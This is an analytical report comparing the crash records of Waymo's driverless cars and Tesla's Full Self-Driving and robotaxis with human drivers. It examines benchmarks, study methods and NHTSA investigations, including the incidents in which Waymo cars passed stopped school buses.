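Injury crashes are common enough to sort by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, divided them into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes also fell by a statistically significant amount. Waymo conducted the study itself and still uses its methods.

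With nearly five times as many miles, the same pattern holds.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
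| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. In most of them, someone else probably hit the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of all companies' driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. The automated car was hit about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every rear-end crash between two cars involves one driver who hits and one who is hit.

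The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, a difference that could easily be chance. Crashes can fall by 82% overall even if a rare type of crash falls little or not at all.

### An outside check by IIHS

IIHS made its own comparison in 2026. Its researchers built their own human benchmark and decided for themselves which of Waymo's crashes to count, although two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

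In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company that ran Level 4 cars. After removing duplicates, they had 977 separate incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 with enough detail to use.

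They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. At least two of the three had to agree; otherwise all three discussed it. They counted "maybe" as yes. Of the 736 crashes, 159 passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. This method reduces the robotaxi count to the crashes that people would report, whereas Waymo raises the human count to allow for unreported crashes.

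Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no confirmed injuries, and if all seven hurt someone, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

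IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it, so the result is not evidence that Waymo drove badly in Austin. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

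Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, where IIHS found a fairly small reduction in crashes of all kinds. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. IIHS counted 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, or 1.87 after adjusting for unreported crashes as Waymo does, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same adjustment brings the IIHS figures to 1.96 and 2.54, almost the same as Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49.

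The IIHS benchmark covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself and weights its benchmark towards the districts its cars use. Waymo's benchmark probably matches its cars' driving more closely, but its claim of a 90% reduction in San Francisco relies heavily on that weighting. Even with the IIHS benchmarks for all four cities, Waymo's latest injury rates would be about two thirds below the human ones.

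### Where the IIHS method could go wrong

Teoh and colleagues compared their judgments of which crashes were reportable with the companies' reports of police involvement. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. The researchers concluded that their method was, if anything, biased against the robotaxis.

The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes had been judged not worth reporting, and even 16% of these is about 49 crashes. If the three percentages, which describe all companies together, also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of its crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be 59%. That may understate the reduction, since police may take an interest in a minor bump because it involves a robotaxi, and their involvement doesn't always lead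 to a crash report.

Another weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the same kind of text, and checked its answers against the coded part of each report, which lists details such as where the car was hit. The coded details indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang's explanation is that the model was influenced by the company's framing. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same descriptions. Descriptions also omit details. Jang's model classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting because the text never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided that error by taking airbag deployments from the coded data.

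Counting towed cars would be simpler than reading descriptions but unfair to robotaxis, because companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Teoh and colleagues say their method is unsustainable because nobody can keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to keep one record per crash so that researchers don't have to remove duplicates. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, but an error would cancel an 82% reduction in injuries only if Waymo had actually driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

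### Do empty cars explain the difference?

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. About 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the Waymo.

Jang estimated how much this matters. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash injured someone. That figure doesn't account for how often cars crash. As a rough test, if all of Waymo's crashes had been as likely to injure someone as those with an occupied car in Jang's sample, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead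 of 183, and the reduction would have been 72%.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures support its case, showing an 82% reduction, the same as for injuries, with no correction for unreported human crashes.

Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, though extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it. If Waymo's cars drove half their miles empty, carrying a passenger one mile would take two miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would be 64%. Human taxi drivers also drive many miles without a passenger, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo.

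Waymo responds to concerns about extra traffic by saying that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. That calculation is wrong, and it understates Waymo's case for trips that replace human driving. With an 82% lower injury rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries increased. But for trips that people would not otherwise have taken by car, every mile adds some risk.

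### Which human drivers are the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. Waymo defends this benchmark as the right way to measure its effect on the roads as they are. A benchmark of only sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to build, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

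Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars (model years 2018 to 2021), so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap. The newer-car comparison doesn't exclude drunk drivers, though.

Professional drivers would be another demanding comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as those drivers did. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles from its pilot service there, too few to support firm conclusions. Waymo says there are still no public figures on professional drivers that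 cover both their mileage and the full range of crash outcomes.

Peter Norton, a transportation researcher at the University of Virginia, objects that a company can achieve a good safety record by making its cars so cautious that they take too long to get anywhere. In KCRW's *Waymo*, he predicts that robotaxi companies will have to choose between slow, safe cars and cars as quick as human drivers. His objection doesn't challenge the crash figures, since miles driven slowly still count, but it does mean that they apply only to the way Waymo drives now, not to a more assertive style meant to shorten trips.

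The comparisons still don't match some driving conditions. Waymo's cities get little snow, and its benchmark doesn't account for the time of day because human mileage figures are annual averages. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark underestimates how often humans would crash in the same conditions.

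Researchers can test most of these choices, because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and a list of the crashes it counts. Waymo also records its mistakes in its release notes. In January 2025, it reported that a data file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, though the published rates had used the correct figures.

### What this establishes about premise 1

The evidence supports the argument's first premise, that the fleet crashes less often than human drivers, for Waymo's driverless cars on surface streets in the areas Waymo has studied. The evidence is stronger for some levels of crash severity than for others.

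The case is strongest for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo has had enough of them that chance is unlikely to explain the reduction, which remains under every reasonable change to the benchmark, though it could be closer to two thirds than to 82%. The estimated reduction is larger for serious injuries and deaths together, but it is based on three crashes. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. For crashes that damage only property, the best evidence is the IIHS study, in which Waymo had 63% fewer of the kind that people would report to the police.

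Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human benchmark, and Waymo says it has driven too little on them to report a separate result. The average therefore provides no direct evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May 2026.

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a comparable rate. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

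Waymo itself doesn't treat a lower crash rate as proof that its cars are safe enough. For that it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Teoh and colleagues likewise write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Under both positions, a fleet can be much safer than people on average and still have a defect that its owner ought to fix.

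## What do Tesla's safety reports show?

Tesla's crash record mostly covers supervised driving, unlike Waymo's, which covers cars with no driver. Its recent figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla has developed since 2020. Owners use Autopilot mainly on highways, while FSD also handles traffic lights, turns and city streets, though it is still a Level 2 system. In early 2026, Tesla reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the whole United States. On those figures, FSD looks eight times safer than American drivers.

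### From quarterly figures to the method of November 2025

In Tesla's first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2018, cars on Autopilot went about 3.3 million miles between crashes, and cars driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, went 1.9 million. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said covers nearly any crash above about 12 miles per hour. Goodall (2023) points out in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that these reports gave only miles per crash, without the number of crashes or the total mileage. Tesla also changed its categories in mid-2021, so later figures don't continue the earlier series.

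Tesla's 2022 Impact Report included a separate crash rate for FSD. According to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), Tesla reported 0.31 crashes per million miles for FSD off the highway, 0.18 for Autopilot and 1.53 for the average American vehicle.

In November 2025, Tesla introduced a new method for reporting FSD collisions. Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. A minor collision sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any moment in the five seconds before impact, so the count includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. It also reports highway and non-highway driving separately.

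Tesla calculates the US average by dividing all the miles driven on American roads by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. (Waymo instead builds its benchmark from crash records in the counties where it operates.) The federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla bases the split on its own customers' crash rates. If manually driven Teslas crash three times as often per mile off the highway as on it, Tesla assumes the same is true of all drivers.

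Under this assumption, Teslas driven manually with active safety features come out about 3.3 times better than the national average both on highways and on other roads. The method forces the two ratios to be equal, so the highway benchmark contains no independent information about how often Americans crash on highways.

The new figures can't be combined with the old ones either. In the third quarter of 2025, when Tesla still used the old method, it reported one crash every 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). Under the new method, Teslas driven by hand with active safety features go more than twice as far between major collisions.

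### How the benchmark changes the result

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts behind the early 2026 figures.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
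| Teslas driven by hand, without active safety features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| All US vehicles | 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8 times |

Over 4.4 billion miles, vehicles crashing at the national rate would have had about 6,700 major collisions, and Teslas driven manually with active safety features would have had about 2,000. Teslas using FSD had 830. About 80% of the apparent reduction in collisions is therefore also present in Teslas driven without FSD.

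Someone who loses access to FSD will drive the same Tesla by hand, so 2.4 is the more relevant ratio. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) made the same point about the first report under the new method. That report gave 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and about 5 million for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, a ratio of 1.8.

Even the factor of eight depends on comparing two different kinds of crash. In May 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment but compared them with federal figures for crashes that needed a tow truck. Many cars need towing even when no airbag went off. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, the mismatch inflated Tesla's advantage by a factor of three. The federal data already listed airbag crashes separately. When Marco Benedetti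 of the University of Michigan used those figures, a claim by Tesla executives that FSD was "10 times safer" shrank to about three times the distance between crashes. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters interviewed called the statistics misleading marketing.

Tesla's method has a related flaw. If any passenger vehicle in a crash had to be towed, the national figure includes every vehicle involved, even one that drove away with a dented bumper. A Tesla that drove away from the same crash would count as a major collision only if its own restraints had deployed.

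Some errors work against Tesla. It counts crashes that deploy restraints other than airbags, such as explosive seat-belt tensioners, and some crashes go unreported to the police. These errors probably matter less than the towing mismatch. If the national benchmark overstates the crash rate by a factor of three, the average American car goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes. That is close to the 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas, even though the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car is 12.8.

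### Road type

Cars crash less often per mile on highways than in cities, so a system that people use mostly on highways will have a low crash rate even if it doesn't make driving safer. Goodall estimated the size of this effect for Autopilot, using Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021.

The estimate needed two outside figures. In a study of 28 cars, nearly all of them Teslas, drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, but only 30% of their other miles. In a larger study of 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them, and 28% of the driving was on freeways. Goodall asked what Autopilot's crash rate would be if its miles had the same mix of roads as in the larger study. That means multiplying the reported rate by

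(0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) ≈ 1.6

The same correction is only about 1% for driving without Autopilot. Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower than that of Teslas driven by hand with active safety features before the adjustment, and 10% lower after it. In two of the eleven quarters, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which Goodall had to assume also applied to Teslas. In Tesla's data for 2025, major collisions were about 3.5 times as frequent off the highway as on it. With that ratio in Goodall's formula, Autopilot's crash rate would have been about a third higher than that of hand-driven Teslas. This estimate isn't reliable because the two sources define highways differently and the driving study was small and mostly from around Boston. But it does mean the quarterly reports never showed that Autopilot made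 Teslas safer.

In 2026, Tesla published much better data in *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application for European approval of FSD. The figures cover North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla says it spent several months checking them with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles: FSD | Hand-driven, with active safety features | Reduction |
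|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector (busier local roads) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% |

Teslas using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas would have had about 752 over the same distance and mix of roads. Accounting for road type therefore reduces FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to 2.0 times. Most of the advantage remains, unlike Autopilot's in Goodall's study.

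The mix of roads also affects comparisons over time. An analyst writing as Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7%. Motorhead says crashes have grown faster than mileage, and counts 950 with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. If so, part of the deterioration comes from more city driving, and an overall average can't separate that effect from worse software.

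### Cars, drivers and easier miles

Comparing FSD with hand-driven Teslas removes the difference between a new Tesla and an old pickup, but the cars in the two groups still differ. The FSD figures on Tesla's dashboard cover only cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer and cameras. The hand-driven group covers 25 billion miles in ten months, about what Tesla's whole American fleet drives in that time, so it must include many older cars.

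Drivers differ too. Goodall used a survey of 424 Tesla owners, nearly half of them aged 55 to 74, and calculated that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters mainly for comparisons with the national average, since the same correction applies to Autopilot and manually driven miles. But owners who pay for FSD may differ from other Tesla owners. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion FSD miles by the 2.9 million American cars equipped for it and got about 2,200 miles per car. Many owners evidently never use FSD or use it only for some trips.

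The choice of trips is harder to correct for. A driver may switch FSD on for a quiet commute and off in heavy rain. The software may also disengage when sun glare blinds its cameras, leaving the human to drive the most dangerous stretch. A discussion in the AI Incident Database describes the same problem with Autopilot. If Autopilot hands over on curves, on badly marked roads or in bad weather, a crash soon afterwards may count as a manual-driving crash, even though the handover contributed to it.

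Tesla accepts much of this criticism in its dashboard. It can't adjust its fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and acknowledges that these factors may influence when people use FSD. It describes the results as "observational associations", not estimates of what FSD causes. On its safety page, Tesla is much less cautious and calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

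The dashboard also includes European results, which are weaker evidence. Tesla's test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would average about 0.2 major collisions over that distance, so a system no safer than they are would have about an 80% chance of having none. EVwire reports that a later European figure fell from 5.2 times better over 65 million kilometres to 4.1 times better over 102 million. If the benchmark stayed the same, the figure for the added 37 million kilometres was about 3 times better.

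### Missing crashes

Tesla relies on its cars to report their own crashes, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data for this reason. According to Koopman, Tesla said in a lawsuit over another crash that it lacked a report the car had sent. NHTSA has also been investigating how Tesla reports crashes.

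The five-second window excludes other crashes. It is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and drivers can take longer than five seconds to understand and respond to a dangerous situation. A longer window would include more crashes that FSD helped to cause, but also some that had nothing to do with it.

Outsiders can't resolve the question from the federal records, because Tesla withholds the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in these redacted records that November. Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. In a letter released in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's public safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also wanted companies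 to report their mileage and the methods behind such claims.

After the adjustment for road type, FSD's advantage in 2025 would disappear if Tesla had missed about 370 major collisions in addition to the 382 it counted, or if people used FSD in conditions half as dangerous as those in which they drove by hand on the same types of road. Tesla seems unlikely to have missed that many collisions. Easier conditions are more plausible, especially combined with newer cars and more careful drivers.

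Koopman concluded that the November 2025 report didn't show whether FSD was safer or more dangerous than driving by hand. The dashboard justifies a little more confidence that FSD is safer. A driver using FSD may well crash less often than one driving the same car by hand, but the advantage is probably less than a factor of two, and Tesla's data can't establish that it exists.

### The driver is part of the result

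Even a perfectly controlled comparison could not separate the software from the driver who supervises it. Suppose that software mistakes would cause e major collisions per million miles if nobody intervened, and that drivers prevent a fraction c of them. The observed rate is then

e × (1 − c)

For FSD, the observed rate in early 2026 was 0.19 major collisions per million miles. Suppose for simplicity that all these collisions began with a software mistake. If drivers catch 9 out of 10 mistakes, the software alone would cause a major collision every 530,000 miles. If they catch 99 out of 100, it would cause one every 53,000 miles. Both cases fit the observed rate, because that rate is the product of how often the software makes such mistakes and the share that drivers miss.

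In practice, other road users cause some of the collisions, so these rates are too high. But no number of supervised miles can determine e without separate information about how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train the software. They described FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, crowding motorcyclists and driving into construction zones. In one case a car nearly hit workers. Near misses like this are not counted as major collisions. Seven of the nine said they would not ride in a Tesla running on FSD, according to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026). Their accounts show what kinds of mistakes FSD makes, but not how often, because their job was to look at footage of things going wrong.

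Better software can make the combination of software and driver more dangerous if drivers respond by paying less attention. Suppose the software makes 19 dangerous mistakes per million miles and drivers catch 99% of them, leaving 0.19 collisions. If an update halves the mistakes but drivers catch only 97%, collisions rise to about 0.29 per million miles. Tesla's data don't suggest that this has happened on city streets, where FSD's rate of major collisions fell by about 40% between 2024 and 2025. On highways the rate rose by 17%, though chance could easily explain that.

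Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization", because the driver, the camera that monitors the driver and the warnings are all part of the system. That is a reasonable defence of a product that requires supervision, but it also means that the product's record can't show that the software is ready to drive alone.

### Tesla's robotaxis

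Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with human safety monitors in the cars. Gioino reports that by mid-January 2026 the fleet had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that American drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 over 800,000 miles. The headline claim that the robotaxis are four times worse than people comes from this comparison.

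The comparison is unfair to Tesla because its statistics count a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 miles per hour, while companies must report much slighter contacts to NHTSA. In the five most recent of the 14 crashes, the robotaxi backed into objects twice, at 1 and 2 miles per hour, was moving at 4 miles per hour in a third crash, was standing still in a collision with a bus, and drove into a fixed object at 17 miles per hour. Only the last of these clearly resembles the crashes in the benchmark. But the severity of some crashes may be understated. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, and later added that someone had gone to hospital.

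Waymo's reports to NHTSA are a closer comparison because they include the same sort of low-speed contact. The IIHS data through 2024 contain about 372 driverless Waymo crashes of all severities in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's 14 crashes come to 17.5 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 29. This suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than Waymo's, even with monitors on board. The evidence isn't strong, because Tesla's mileage is an estimate, the cities differ and the reporting rules changed in 2025.

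Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car built as a robotaxi, into service in the autumn of 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the first two months of service. Four happened during driverless robotaxi trips at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. These counts can't be turned into a crash rate without the Cybercabs' mileage.

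The robotaxi record is also an imperfect measure of how FSD would perform in owners' cars without a driver supervising it. Before the Austin launch, Tesla filmed and labelled the streets in the service area in detail, and Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash filings. Owners use FSD on roads that Tesla hasn't prepared in this way, and they have no remote operators to help.

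A crash rate would also leave out one of the latest complaints about these cars, that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. In October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition making this allegation. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists four reported incidents, none of which involved a crash.

### The 40 percent claim and the crossing trucks

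In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a Florida highway, which led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot and Tesla's automatic emergency braking. The agency closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, explaining that such emergency systems were not designed to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. It also reported that crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla cited this drop as evidence that Autopilot saved lives.

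The figure compared cars before and after they received Autosteer, not miles driven with Autosteer on against miles driven with it off. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective the technology was. By then Quality Control Systems, a small American research firm, was suing for the underlying data, which covered 43,781 cars. The firm published its analysis in February 2019.

The firm found that the mileage at which a car received Autosteer was missing for more than half of the cars. If a car's last recorded mileage before the installation was 5,000 and its first afterwards was 15,000, it drove the 10,000 miles in between partly without Autosteer and partly with it. NHTSA left those miles out of both totals but still counted the crashes. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and most of the missing miles belonged to cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer.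 This inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate and made Autosteer appear to reduce crashes.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods. Among them, the crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The data didn't support a 40% reduction, but they also don't prove that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the group was only 13% of the cars and may not have been typical. Tesla objected to the analysis on those grounds.

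On 1 March 2019, a few weeks after the analysis appeared, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, found that the driver had turned Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at 68 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the software braked or steered away.

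In both cases, the NTSB identified the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation as causes, and criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention. After the first crash, it recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told investigators that roads with crossing traffic were outside Autopilot's operating domain, but still let drivers use it there. In its report on the second crash, the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that such systems had adequate safeguards.

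Even if the 40% figure had been correct, the case for fixing this failure would have been the same. Autosteer could have prevented many crashes in which cars drift out of their lanes without preventing any crashes into trailers. The relevant evidence was how the car responded to crossing vehicles, and after 2016 both Tesla and NHTSA knew that it might not respond at all.

### FSD in glare, fog and dust

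NHTSA is now investigating a similar question about FSD. In 2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system and relying on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this software fails in such conditions.

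NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began working on an improved detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes there may have been more crashes, because Tesla said limits in its data kept it from identifying them consistently.

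On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's latest public step is *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2 July letter that gave Tesla until 12 August to respond. Among other things, it asks why Tesla changed its degraded-vision warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has not announced a recall.

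Nine crashes are about 1% of the 830 major collisions in Tesla's early 2026 figures, so preventing all of them would hardly change FSD's average. But Tesla has used the size of its fleet to reassure people about this kind of rare event. One public statement that NHTSA asked Tesla to justify says that the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

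NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode. That would let the agency check the overall rates for FSD and manual driving. To work out how often FSD fails in poor visibility, NHTSA would also need to know how many of those miles Teslas drove in glare, fog or dust.

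## Can a fleet be safer than people overall and worse in one situation?

A fleet can crash far less often than people overall and still be much more dangerous than they are in one kind of situation. An overall crash rate gives each situation only as much weight as its share of the driving. If a fleet drives a share pᵢ of its miles in situation i and crashes there at the rate rᵢ, its overall rate is

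R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Take an invented fleet that crashes at 0.2 times the human rate everywhere except in one situation, where it is 10 times worse than people. That situation makes up 0.01% of its miles. If people crash equally often everywhere, the fleet's overall rate, as a multiple of theirs, is

0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.201

Without the failure it would be 0.200. The company could truthfully report about 80% fewer crashes than human drivers in both cases.

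The failure would be just as hard to find in a record as long as Waymo's. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes. The invented fleet would have had about 205 from ordinary driving and one from the failure. Chance typically moves a count of that size up or down by about 14, so nobody could detect the extra crash in the total. The fleet could be 8,000 times as dangerous as people in that one situation before its overall crash rate rose to theirs.

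People crash more often in some situations than in others, and the more dangerous ones affect the overall comparison more. If human drivers were 20 times as likely to crash in this situation as on an average mile, the fleet's overall crash rate would be 0.22 times theirs, still a 78% reduction.

### The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must generally stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early.

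Waymo traced the behaviour to features meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused the problem until a driverless software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and as a result it sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

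The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

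The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its own buses. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo. The district found the violations only because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars.

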